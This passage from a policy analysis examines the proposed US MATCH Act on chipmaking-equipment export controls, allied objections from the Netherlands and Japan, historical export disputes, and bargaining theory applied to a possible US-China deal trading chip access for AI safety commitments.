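BIS treated chipmaking equipment similarly. When it extended the rule to more machines in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Washington would tighten its own rules first and give the Dutch and Japanese time to follow.

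Exemptions from American controls can work well when an ally has something to gain from them. The Netherlands put ASML's 1970i and 1980i lithography machines on its own control list 11 months after Washington claimed control over them, which freed ASML from the American requirement. This is the best recent evidence that pressure on the Dutch works, though they may have been planning the change anyway.

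However, an ally can approve sales that BIS would refuse and still keep its exemption. Senator Ricketts says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that US restrictions on equipment are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". He also argues that Beijing easily uses front companies to get around rules aimed at particular Chinese companies. The MATCH Act would therefore apply controls on the most important machines to all of China.

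### How the deadline would work

Baumgartner offered a revised text in the U.S. House in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It would put the head of BIS and the secretary of state in charge, in coordination with the Energy and Defense departments.

| Deadline | Date if signed in late December 2026 | What officials must do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Late March 2027 | Finish the first review of equipment and factories |
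| 120 days | Late April 2027 | Report to Congress on talks with allies |
| 240 days | Late August 2027 | Certify that every ally has matched US controls, or list those that haven't |
| 300 days | Late October 2027 | The same, if Commerce uses its one waiver |
| Five years | Late December 2031 | The act expires |

The review would identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that no country of concern makes in high volume and at comparable quality. Under the act, the list must cover at least certain existing US control categories, including one for lithography machines. Officials would also have to consider parts such as lasers, optics and the chucks that hold a wafer in place. To leave one of those parts off, they would have to certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged on the list.

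They would also list factories, including plants in China that make advanced chips and any facility of a Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment. Foreign companies such as Samsung could keep supplying the plants they already run in China. The original bill named five Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The June text refers to a 2022 law that names three: SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

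To satisfy the act, an ally would need to require licenses for chokepoint equipment going anywhere in China, with a presumption of denial, and licenses for servicing it. It would also need a presumption of denial for nearly anything going to a listed factory. But under the June text, an ally could also comply through "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". This could help the Dutch, whose policy does not single out any country. A Dutch minister could formally keep that policy and refuse applications to export to China one by one.

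If officials could not certify that every ally had done this, the commerce secretary "shall impose" US controls on equipment from the countries that had not. To do so, the act would greatly extend American jurisdiction. The June text would cover a machine with any controlled American content, instead of applying the usual 25% threshold for American parts. It would also cover any machine that contains a chip presumably made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does.

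Suppose a Chinese company wants to buy an ASML 1980i in September 2027 for a factory that makes older kinds of chips. Under present rules, ASML needs only a Dutch license. If the Netherlands had missed the deadline, ASML would also need a BIS license, with a presumption of denial. If the buyer were one of SMIC's advanced factories, the act would require Commerce to prohibit the shipment.

### Is servicing banned or licensed?

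On 7 December, Darroch (2026) reported in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that the act would bar ASML from servicing machines it had already sold to Chinese customers. The June text is softer, since it would require a US license for servicing at listed factories. It defines servicing broadly enough to include repairs, software updates and remote troubleshooting.

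How much softer depends on how BIS would judge the applications, which the text leaves unclear. One clause requires officials to certify that equipment exports face a presumption of denial. The next requires them to certify that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard". That could mean the same presumption of denial, which for ASML would come close to a ban, or only that Washington and its allies must treat applications alike.

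### How the versions differ

The June amendment gives allies more time than the original. The House's *MATCH Act* (2026) set 60 days for the first review, and FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for the bill, said allies would have 150 days to match US controls. ChinaTalk found that the House and Senate bills differed mainly in tone. Roll Call describes the Senate version in the defense bill package as having the same two stages, first negotiation and then US controls on firms from countries that refuse.

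The extra time could decide whether an ally can comply. After the three governments reached their understanding in January 2023, Japan's first controls took about 180 days to come into force and the Dutch ones nearly 220. Although both governments had agreed to act, they would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one.

The MATCH Act's place in the negotiated defense bill was still uncertain in early December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The report appeared hours before House Republicans published the negotiated text on 8 December. On 7 December, Tim Scott still expected all three chip bills to go through. If Congress leaves the MATCH Act out, sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.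 Democrats helped write it, so it could survive a change of majority.

### What would the act require of a president?

Nothing currently obliges BIS to extend American rules to ASML or Tokyo Electron, so a president can promise Beijing that it won't. The June text would make that promise much harder to keep, because Commerce would have to act against any ally on the list and any ally that matched US controls and later weakened them. The second duty covers changes in licensing practice as well as in the written rules, so it would apply if a Dutch minister quietly approved more machines.

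The commerce secretary could use the waiver only once, to extend the deadline by up to 60 days, and would have to certify that an ally was already taking concrete steps to adopt controls at least as strict as the American ones. The act has no general national-interest waiver like the one that let presidents approve satellite launches in the 1990s.

A president who wanted to spare ASML would do better to use the certification. Officials could declare that Dutch licensing already had "the same practical effect" as American controls. They could also submit the certification confidentially, which would oblige the committees to keep it from the public. Officials would take a risk by signing a false certification, but they might safely sign a generous one, because nobody outside the two governments knows exactly how the Dutch decide each application.

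The text leaves room for delay in other ways. It sets a date for listing the allies that have not complied, but no date by which Commerce must then impose controls on them. Another clause says that nothing in the act directs the agency heads to adopt controls that allies don't match. The sponsors probably meant it to protect American toolmakers, but a reluctant administration might cite it to justify doing nothing. That argument is weak because the duty to extend controls falls on the commerce secretary, whom the clause doesn't mention.

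Courts would probably not settle the matter, because the June text applies ECRA's limits on judicial review. A lawsuit is still more plausible here than over chip licenses. If Commerce ignored the law, Applied Materials and Lam Research could lose sales to foreign rivals, which would give them an injury to show and money to recover. But they also have good reason not to sue BIS, because they depend on it for their own licenses.

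### Could a president settle with Beijing by leaving ASML alone?

Suppose that in 2028 Beijing offers an AI safety commitment if ASML can keep servicing immersion machines at SMIC, and the Netherlands has missed the deadline. The president could tell the Justice Department and BIS not to pursue ASML for working without a US license. ASML would be unwise to rely on that, because the government generally has five years to bring an export case, so the next administration could penalize it until 2033 for servicing done in 2028. Washington could punish ASML easily, since the company builds light sources in San Diego and sells machines to American chipmakers. Tokyo Electron also has American customers to lose.

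The act would require BIS to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers when Commerce imposed the controls, describing the rules and the penalties for breaking them. That would make it hard for either company to claim ignorance.

A license would be much safer for ASML, and the president could have BIS issue one. BIS could do so even under a presumption of denial, and the June text does not clearly apply that standard to servicing. The MATCH Act would give a president something new to trade. At present, the president can deliver only the American spare parts for a Dutch machine. Under the act, the president could threaten to stop most servicing at a listed factory and then offer to allow it. ASML would still need Dutch licenses for controlled parts and software.

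The Dutch would have reason to resent this, especially after the Nexperia dispute. Washington would have taken partial control of ASML's business on security grounds and then used that control to win a concession from China.

### The allies' objections

The Dutch government's main objection is about sovereignty. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby in Washington that week, said, "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect." Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party owns the outlet and benefits from publicizing a quarrel between allies, but Jetten's position matches what Dutch ministers have said elsewhere. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, says allies should agree on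 controls through consultation.

Supporters can reply that Washington may set conditions on the use of American technology. That argument is persuasive for a laser built in San Diego, but much less so for a Dutch machine whose only connection with the United States is a chip from a factory with some American tools.

The Dutch also worry about lost sales. Darroch reports that the investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected Chinese demand for less advanced machines to disappear under the act. That loss would hurt ASML, but the company is selling record amounts elsewhere. The Dutch objection also partly supports the sponsors' case, because it shows how much equipment China still buys from one allied company.

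Japan's position is harder to establish, because the public argument has been mostly between Washington and the Europeans. IO+ notes that the act could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Tokyo Electron may have the most to lose, because the act would cover any machine that China cannot make in volume at similar quality, even one for older kinds of chips. Tokyo Electron's coating machines might fit that description. Japan also needs American support in its dispute with Beijing, which may make it reluctant to oppose Washington openly.

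American toolmakers have mixed interests. They would gain if Dutch and Japanese rivals faced the same limits, as Ricketts promises. But the June text would require new US rules on their own equipment within 240 days. Commerce could use the waiver to give the allies another 60 days, but not to extend the US deadline, and American companies could lose Chinese orders to foreign rivals in the meantime. The act forbids using the waiver in a way that harms US companies' technological lead, so Commerce might find the waiver hard to use at all.

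In their letter of 3 September, American trade groups argued that the measure would undermine diplomacy with allies. The sponsors answer that the act begins with diplomacy and sets a deadline for it. They argue that allies who can wait indefinitely have little reason to agree. The slow changes since 2022 give that view some support, but the Dutch and Japanese added controls several times without such a law.

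### What happened after Toshiba and Kongsberg?

Congress has punished allied companies over exports before. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large machine tools for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries. Toshiba Machine had also misdescribed the tools to Japanese officials. American officials said the tools would help Soviet submarines run more quietly, although the Soviet navy had begun making them quieter before the tools arrived.

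The case became public in 1987. At the end of June, the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from both companies for at least two years, and members of the House smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the next day. Within months, Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more export inspectors. Norway also tightened its rules.

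The final penalties were much weaker than the Senate's. The trade act of August 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years. The parent companies lost only US government contracts, with exceptions, after Toshiba and its American customers lobbied hard against a wider ban. Japan had passed its reforms almost a year earlier, so the threat of penalties seems to have achieved more than the penalties themselves.

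The Toshiba Machine case gives the MATCH Act only limited support. The company had broken Japanese law, and Tokyo already accepted the rule that Congress wanted it to enforce, so Japan could respond in 1987 by catching offenders. Under the act, ASML would face American penalties for sales that the Dutch government had licensed, and the Netherlands would have to adopt a policy that its ministers say they oppose.

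In 1982 Washington tried and failed to make allied companies follow export controls that their governments had not agreed to. That June, President Ronald Reagan extended US controls to foreign companies that were using American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments told their companies to honor their contracts, and several did. Washington cut some of those companies off from American goods, but lifted the controls in November.

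The MATCH Act falls between these cases. The Dutch and Japanese accept that China should not get the best machines, but they disagree with Washington about older machines, servicing and who decides.

### Would allies design out American parts?

Foreign companies can respond to American controls by avoiding American parts, as one European satellite maker did after Congress tightened satellite exports in 1998. ASML could avoid some American parts in its older machines, because Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, makes the kind of laser they need. EUV machines would be far harder to change, because no other supplier has a comparable light source ready.

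The June text would also make it less useful legally to redesign a machine without American parts, because the machine would still be covered if it contained a chip made with American tools. But a redesign could still weaken Washington in practice. If ASML replaced a laser from San Diego with one from Japan, Washington could no longer withhold the part and would have to rely on fines and on ASML's need for American customers.

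Losing voluntary cooperation may matter sooner. Dutch customs officers see what leaves the country, and ASML's engineers know where its machines are and which ones have moved. American officials needed that kind of information when they suspected an EUV machine had reached China. A Dutch government that felt coerced could do only what the act requires and stop volunteering what it knows. It could also decline to add new machines to its list, or wait for the act to expire after five years.

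The threat may still work if Congress never has to carry it out. The Netherlands could tighten its own licensing before the deadline. The Dutch government would then keep control of the decisions, and ASML would not have to obey an American order that China might punish it for following. But China could also punish the Netherlands for tightening. Its embassy in Washington said in July that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains would "receive no support" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Dutch politics may be the larger obstacle. Jetten and Sjoerdsma have promised to do everything in their power to get the act scrapped, which would make it hard for them to adopt its terms as their own policy.

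## When do tied hands help a negotiator?

Dutch ministers have publicly promised to fight the MATCH Act, which makes it harder for them to give way to Washington. Negotiators sometimes limit themselves this way on purpose, because an opponent who knows they can't concede may concede instead.

A US president could benefit in the same way from a law against selling Blackwell chips. The president could tell Xi that H200s are the most the United States can offer, and Xi would have reason to believe it. But China may decide that H200s aren't enough. The law also wouldn't show that the United States will keep delivering what it has offered.

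### Gaining by being unable to concede

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is the classic statement of the idea that tied hands can help a negotiator. It became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled thinking of the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

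Schelling's main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by making one of his own choices worse, and Schelling concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

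He applied this to Congress. If the executive is free to make the best deal it can, foreign governments may hold out because they expect the United States to give in rather than end the talks. If a law fixes the American position, and Congress clearly won't change it in time, they have less reason to hold out.

The tactic can fail if the commitment can be undone. The seller of the house could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, Nvidia or the White House could ask Congress to change a chip law, so the law binds a president only as firmly as Congress resists. The tactic can also fail if the other side ties its own hands. There is no sale if the seller has bound himself to accept no less than $19,000 and the buyer has bound himself to pay less.

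A negotiator who cannot concede is also harder to extort. In Schelling's example, a trade official has authority to discuss only cheese and cars, so it is hard to pressure him by threatening some other tariff. China's restrictions on magnets worked in 2025 partly because BIS could drop its software license requirement at once. If a statute banned Blackwell exports, China would gain less by withholding minerals to get the chips, though it could still withhold them to get something the president was free to give.

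### How Congress changes the range of deals

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a leader as playing two games at once, one with a foreign government and one at home. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would get the consent needed at home. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

A small win-set, meaning that few possible deals would win approval at home, can help a negotiator get better terms. While negotiating the Panama Canal treaty, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept it. But a small win-set also makes failure more likely. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina each rejected tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and it became clear that no agreement would satisfy both.

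An invented example shows both effects. China offers a fixed commitment on AI safety in return for relaxed chip controls, with relaxation measured from 0 (none) to 100 (full). The president would accept up to 60 and Congress up to 30. China needs at least 20.

| | Possible deals | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| President alone, China needs 20 | 20–60 | 40 |
| Congress must agree, China needs 20 | 20–30 | 25 |
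| President alone, China needs 40 | 40–60 | 50 |
| Congress must agree, China needs 40 | None | None |

If the two governments split the difference, Washington concedes 15 fewer points for the same Chinese commitment because of Congress's limit. If the split is uneven, a tough Chinese negotiator might get 55 points from a president acting alone, but no more than 30 if Congress had to agree. If China needs at least 40, however, Congress's limit makes a deal impossible.

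The president won't know China's minimum in advance. One way to measure the president's gain is how far the deal falls below 60, the most the president would have given. If China needs 20, the president gains 20 points without Congress's limit and 35 with it. If China needs 40, the president gains 10 points without the limit and nothing with it. If the two cases are equally likely, the average gain is 15 points without the limit and 17.5 with it. The limit helps on average if the chance that China needs 40 is below 60%.

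That calculation depends on how much the president wants the AI commitment. For a president willing to go to 100, the break-even chance falls to about 54%, because that president loses more if the deal fails. The average also doesn't show that half the cases have no safety commitment.

Congress's limit of 30 may move too. Putnam points out that an international deal can win over domestic opponents by giving them something they couldn't get at home. A senator who opposes selling H200s for money might accept some sales in return for a commitment that inspectors could check. A stronger Chinese offer that raised Congress's limit from 30 to 45 would make a deal possible even if China needed 40.

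### How well does Schelling's claim hold up?

Political scientists have built many mathematical models of the Schelling conjecture, the claim that constraints at home help a negotiator abroad. In Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification*, two negotiators take turns making proposals, which a third player on one side must then ratify. If that player refuses, the talks continue and the delay hurts everyone. The need for ratification consistently helps that side's negotiator, even when the ratifier prefers every possible deal to no deal, because the ratifier can hold out for more. This fails only in extreme cases, when the negotiators are very impatient and the subject is hard to divide.

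Humphreys's model assumes that everyone considers no agreement the worst outcome, but many members of Congress would prefer a permanent ban on Blackwell sales to almost any relaxation. The model is more useful for showing which disagreements with a ratifier help a negotiator. A negotiator gains if the ratifier is more skeptical about matters on which the two countries disagree, such as the number of chips. But if both negotiators wanted joint AI safety inspections, opposition from Congress would be a handicap.

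*International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* models talks in which both negotiators can face domestic constraints. A negotiator with a tight constraint gets a better deal than if neither side had any, provided the other side's constraint is loose or moderate. But when the negotiators lack full information, the tightly constrained one can get a worse deal instead. This is a serious problem for talks with China, whose internal politics are hard to see. Putnam, following Schelling, thinks an entrenched dictatorship is less able to claim that domestic pressure rules out a deal. Xi could still point to China's policy of making its own chips, which officials have already enforced by telling companies not to buy H20s.

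Elections can also distort the bargaining. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawks can renegotiate more effectively after an election because they can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters choose the candidate who will do best in future, a hawk may reject a pre-election deal that would benefit both countries, presumably because settling the dispute would remove one reason to vote for the hawk. So even if a constraint improves the terms on offer, a president may not want to accept them.

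Evidence from real negotiations comes mainly from Europe. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) argues that the EU often did well against the United States because its institutions gave its negotiators more bargaining power. EU negotiators need the support of member governments, which limits what they can concede. American negotiators could also cite Congress as a constraint, so having some constraint at home was evidently not enough to gain the advantage.

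König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, tested the claim on the negotiations for the EU's 1997 Amsterdam Treaty. They had data on governments' positions on 228 issues, and used opinion polls to estimate where parties in the national parliaments would resist change. Their model treated a government with more resistance at home as more patient, and so harder to push. They measured how far its predictions were from the actual treaty.

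On policy issues, the most accurate version of the model treated the talks as a bargain between Finland, the most constrained government, and the European Parliament. Overall, the final treaty came closest to what Denmark wanted. Denmark needed five-sixths of its parliament or a referendum to ratify the treaty, and its voters had already rejected the previous one in 1992. Governments deeply at odds with their parliaments generally did badly, which fits an earlier model by Milner and Rosendorff in which a hawkish legislature helps a negotiator only up to a point.

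The Amsterdam study offers moderate support for Schelling. Its best prediction, with Finland, missed the treaty by 0.70 units on the study's map of positions, but a version with Britain did almost as well, missing by 0.76. Denmark may also have ended up near the final treaty because it already wanted moderate changes. Because the model assumes that constraints give a government power, a good fit doesn't rule out other explanations.

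Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a commitment. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) studied games in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. In one version, the second player could first commit to rejecting low offers. In theory, that player should demand almost everything, since the proposer would still prefer a little to nothing. Second players did use their commitments to get more, but they demanded less than the theory predicted and less than proposers do in the ordinary game, where the incentives are the same.

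People may hold back because they care about fairness or fear that an insulted partner will refuse. Governments may have the same fear, so a congressional limit could improve a president's terms by less than the 15 points in the example.

A commitment can also prevent agreement. *To Commit or not to Commit* (2014) models two parties negotiating over a public good, which benefits both no matter who pays for it. Each party knows only its own costs. In the model, agreement becomes less likely if one party commits to a position in advance. AI safety is partly a public good, since both countries would benefit if neither built a system it couldn't control. If Congress fixes its limit before talks begin, it may rule out deals the negotiators would otherwise have found.

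This work makes it plausible that a constraint can improve a negotiator's terms, but it is weaker evidence about a bargain between the United States and China. European governments know a lot about each other's parliaments and expect to keep cooperating after a failed vote, while China might respond to an American refusal by putting more money into Huawei.

### Believable threats and believable promises

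A threat and a promise need different kinds of commitment. If a president threatens to withhold Blackwell chips unless China accepts inspections, a ban on selling them makes it believable to Beijing that the president won't give in and sell them anyway. But if the president promises to keep selling H200s in return for inspections, the Blackwell ban doesn't assure Beijing that Washington will continue those sales once it has what it wanted.

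Schelling uses a company's "right" to be sued to illustrate the second problem. Lenders and customers would avoid a company they couldn't sue, even though nobody wants a lawsuit. A president has a similar problem because ECRA limits judicial review, so neither Nvidia nor a Chinese buyer could usually make BIS honor a promise to keep controls loose.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down, such as voters' anger over a broken pledge. Or they can sink costs by paying in advance, as a government does when it mobilizes troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

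Both methods could apply to chips. A president who publicly swears never to sell Blackwells would suffer politically for selling them later. A president who wants Beijing to trust a promise of H200s could spend months getting Congress to approve it, which a president planning to break the promise would be less likely to do. Lisa Martin's *The President and International Commitments* (2003) makes the same argument about treaties. Presidents can usually avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, so choosing the slower and more difficult treaty process signals that they intend to comply.

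In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Martin argues that governments cooperate more when legislatures take part, because legislative participation makes promises more believable. Lawmakers who helped shape a bargain have more reason to pass the laws it needs and less reason to undo it. This is almost the reverse of Schelling's point that Congress is useful because it stops the executive from agreeing to more.

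In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tested whether agreements with stronger approval last longer. He examined 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, using the statistical methods medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. Treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, lasted longer than agreements that relied on simple majorities in both houses. Nyarko attributes this to the political difficulty of winning the Senate's consent.

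As Koremenos (2019) notes, Nyarko uses the longer life of treaties as a proxy for their durability. But an agreement's lifespan is an imperfect guide to how serious the commitment was. An agreement to build a dam can end because the dam is finished, while a treaty that nobody uses can stay in force for decades. The result is also hard to apply to chips because both kinds of agreement in the comparison had some backing from Congress, so it doesn't measure how long a promise made by a president alone would last.

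A chip bargain might not be a formal agreement. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) find in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that executive agreements have replaced treaties over several decades and that nonbinding agreements are now overshadowing both. The 2025 exchanges with China fit that trend, since each government changed or suspended its own rules.

### What is a lasting promise worth?

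Suppose an executive promise would be worth 60 to China if it lasted, and has a 40% chance of lasting. Its expected value to China is 0.4 × 60, or 24. If Congress backs a promise worth 30 that has a 90% chance of lasting, the expected value is 0.9 × 30, or 27, so the smaller offer is worth more to China.

Durability also changes the first example. The midpoint deal without Congress was 40, but with a 40% chance of lasting, it is worth only 16 to China, which needs 20. The president would have to promise at least 50, since 0.4 × 50 is 20. With Congress's backing, a promise of about 22 would be enough. If China needs 40, a president acting alone could not have made any of the deals between 40 and 60 in the table.

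Putnam reaches the same conclusion in general terms. A government that doubts whether the other side can deliver will ask for more to compensate. It may also pretend to doubt this to get a better offer, so Chinese complaints about Congress are poor evidence of what Beijing expects.

These results depend heavily on the probabilities. If Beijing thought the executive promise had a 50% chance of lasting, the offer of 60 would be worth 30 and would beat the smaller one. The two offers would be worth the same if that chance were 45%.

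The calculation also assumes that a broken promise is worth nothing, but chips that have already arrived keep working. If China receives a quarter of the benefit before any reversal, the executive promise is worth 33 (a 40% chance of the full 60 and a 60% chance of 15), and the promise backed by Congress is worth 27.75. Durability therefore matters less for a quick shipment than for a benefit delivered over years, such as continued servicing of chipmaking machines.

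The 90% figure holds only if Congress backs the relaxation itself, perhaps by ordering BIS to grant the licenses for as long as China complies. Under a law that only forbids anything above 30, BIS could still withdraw every license below the limit. If the promise of 30 had only a 40% chance of lasting, it would be worth 12 to China. Congress would then have made the offer smaller without making it more reliable, and China would refuse it.

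A weakness of the 50% cap in the negotiated defense bill is that it allows some H200 sales but, as far as press reports show, doesn't require BIS to license any. Congress's consent to those sales may still make a later ban a little less likely.

### Which constraints meet the conditions?

A constraint can improve a president's terms only if Beijing sees it and believes it is real. Beijing must also lack a better alternative to a deal, and someone must still be able to approve the deal.

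| Constraint | Can Beijing see it? | Is it real? | Beijing's alternative | Who can say yes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with no end date | Yes | Yes, if the government enforces it | Make, rent or smuggle chips | Congress, usually with 60 senators |
| Review of each sale | Yes, but not how a vote will go | Barely, if the president wants the sale | Wait for the review to end | The president |
| Ban for 18 months | Yes, including its last day | Until it expires | Wait for it to expire | Congress now, the president later |
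| Allied license | Partly, because ministers decide case by case | Yes | Approach the ally directly | The ally's minister |

A ban with no end date gives a president the clearest reason to refuse. Putnam writes that a negotiator should try to show that the proposed deal is certain to win approval at home, but that one slightly better for the other side would probably fail. Before the 1978 Bonn summit, President Jimmy Carter persuaded German chancellor Helmut Schmidt that Congress and the public would not accept an immediate end to US oil price controls but could accept one by 1981. The House's June text on chips would draw a similar line between the H200 and Blackwells.

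That helps only if China would settle for H200s. If it would accept only Blackwells, 41 senators can prevent a deal that the president and most of Congress support. A national-interest waiver would solve this problem but weaken the president's reason to refuse, because Beijing would ask the president to use it. Schelling makes the same point about threats, which lose credibility if the other side can see a loophole.

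A congressional review does little to improve the president's terms. Beijing can work out that 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto, so it has no reason to lower its demands. The review could also make the president's promise less believable. If 57 senators vote against an H200 sale and it goes ahead anyway, China gets the chips but learns that most of the Senate would like to stop the next shipment. Iran's leaders had similar reason to doubt that the US would stick to the nuclear deal.

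Beijing would learn more from a vote to approve a bargain. In the 1960s Congress refused to carry out a tariff concession that American negotiators had promised in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. Putnam recounts that the Trade Act of 1974 then guaranteed future agreements a vote without amendments, partly to reassure foreign governments. A similar vote on a chip agreement could give Beijing evidence that Congress supports it, and the president could still say before the vote what Congress would reject.

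The 18-month ban is a weaker version of Schelling's example, because his foreign government knows the law won't change in time, while Beijing knows when the ban is due to end. Suppose Beijing can have a deal worth 25 now or wait for one worth 40 after the ban expires. If the delay reduces the value of either deal by a fifth, the later deal is worth 32. If Congress extends the ban, Beijing can still take the smaller deal, by then worth 20. Beijing should therefore wait if it thinks the ban has more than about a 42% chance of expiring on time. A president who wants concessions in 2027 would benefit from signs that Congress will extend the ban.

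An ally's veto is real because no US president can remove it. A president can truthfully tell Xi that only the Dutch government can license an EUV machine. But Beijing can approach the Dutch directly, much as Schelling's seller can approach the person who took the bet. It could offer them access to minerals or threaten to cut it off. Dutch licensing decisions are also less predictable than a statutory limit, so Beijing may keep asking to find out what the minister would accept.

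### An excuse, or proof of hostility?

Beijing may decide that a president is using Congress as an excuse. Leaders do pretend to be more reluctant than they are. Schmidt acted as if other governments had forced him to accept an economic stimulus at Bonn, although Putnam finds that he privately wanted one. Chinese officials can see that the White House got chip provisions removed from the defense bill in 2025 and the ZTE ban removed in 2018. If Trump signs a Blackwell ban in 2026, they may reasonably conclude that he could have stopped it.

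But a constraint can work even if the president wanted it. Schelling's buyer makes his bet on purpose, and the seller still can't get $17,000. Beijing mainly needs to know whether the president could get the ban lifted now. That usually takes 60 senators, so a president would need votes from both parties. Suspicion that the president wanted the constraint weakens it more when it is a review, which a president can usually win, or a ban with an easy waiver.

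A president could try to prove that Congress is a real obstacle by submitting a larger deal and letting it fail, a tactic that Putnam mentions. But the president would lose a public vote, and the senators who rejected the deal might then find it harder to support a smaller one.

The opposite reading is that Congress will restrict China's access to chips whatever China does. This would be more harmful because it affects the promise as well as the refusal. If Beijing thought that a congressional promise of 30 had only a 60% chance of lasting, the promise's value would fall from 27 to 18, below the 20 that China needs. China would also have more reason to spend the money on its own chip industry.

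That fear has some basis. Congress kept the Jackson–Vanik amendment in force for Russia until 2012, 18 years after Clinton certified that Russia fully complied. The House's June text bans Blackwell-class chips without naming anything China could do to end the ban. But lawmakers support the restrictions for different reasons. Some object to any powerful chip in China, while others object mainly to a president selling chips without Congress's approval. Beijing might win over the second group.

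Chinese officials may misjudge which group is larger. Putnam cites research on international crises that found governments seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and usually did it badly. If Beijing thinks the president is using Congress as an excuse, it will probably keep asking for Blackwell chips. It may stop negotiating over chips if it thinks Congress will stay hostile whatever China does. Congress could make both mistakes less likely by specifying in the law what China would have to do for the ban to end and who would decide whether China had done it.

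## What could a president still offer China in an AI agreement?

A president who wanted Beijing to accept commitments on AI safety could offer chips, memory, rented computing power, relief from restrictions for a Chinese company, a promise not to add new rules, or help getting chipmaking machines. For most of these, the president now needs only to instruct BIS. The machines would also require a Dutch minister's approval, and the defense bill would give Congress a say over exports of the most powerful chips.

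### The possible concessions

"President" in this table means BIS acting on the president's instructions. The defense bill column assumes Congress passes the provisions that press reports describe, including the MATCH Act, which was still not certain to be in the bill in early December 2026.

| Concession | Consent needed now | Consent needed under the defense bill | How fast could Washington reverse it? | Could an ally block it? |
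|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 licenses | President | President, up to the 50% cap and after a reported 30-day review; Congress above the cap | At once for chips not yet shipped | Probably not |
| Blackwell licenses | President | Congress for at least 18 months, then the president | At once for chips not yet shipped | Probably not |
| High-bandwidth memory | President | President, as far as press reports show | At once for memory not yet shipped | South Korea could hold back its own companies |
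| Remote access to chips abroad | President | President, unless the bill bans rentals outright | Within days | The host country could |
| Removing a company from the Entity List | President, except for Huawei | The same, but listed factories would stay cut off from key equipment | Within days | No |
| A pause on new rules | President | President, except for rules the bill requires | Overnight | No |
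| Older lithography machines | Dutch minister | Dutch minister, and BIS if the Netherlands misses its deadline | Not at all once delivered | Yes |
| Servicing | President for American parts, Dutch minister for controlled Dutch ones | BIS for restricted machines, plus the Dutch minister | At once, though the factory's output would fall slowly | Yes |

The last two rows depend on details that negotiators changed late. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls, 90 fewer than in the June text. If Trump signs the bill in late December, the deadline would fall in late May 2027. Negotiators also replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for US permission, so a president could still offer that permission to Beijing.

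High-bandwidth memory may be the most valuable item that Congress has not acted on, because Huawei needs it for its Ascend chips. The argument against offering it is that more memory would help Huawei replace the American hardware that David Sacks wanted Chinese companies to keep using.

A president could offer to remove Huawei from the Entity List, but the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 requires the commerce secretary to first certify to Congress that the company has met several conditions. Removing SMIC requires no such certification, but under the June text of the MATCH Act, SMIC would still be unable to buy the most important chipmaking machines.

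An AI agreement would have to last for years, so it matters whether Washington could respond to a breach. Washington can't recover chips, memory or machines after delivery. It could cut off rented computing within days, and an advanced factory would slowly lose output without ASML's maintenance. Rented computing and maintenance therefore suit a long agreement better than a single large shipment would.

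### What the talks settled

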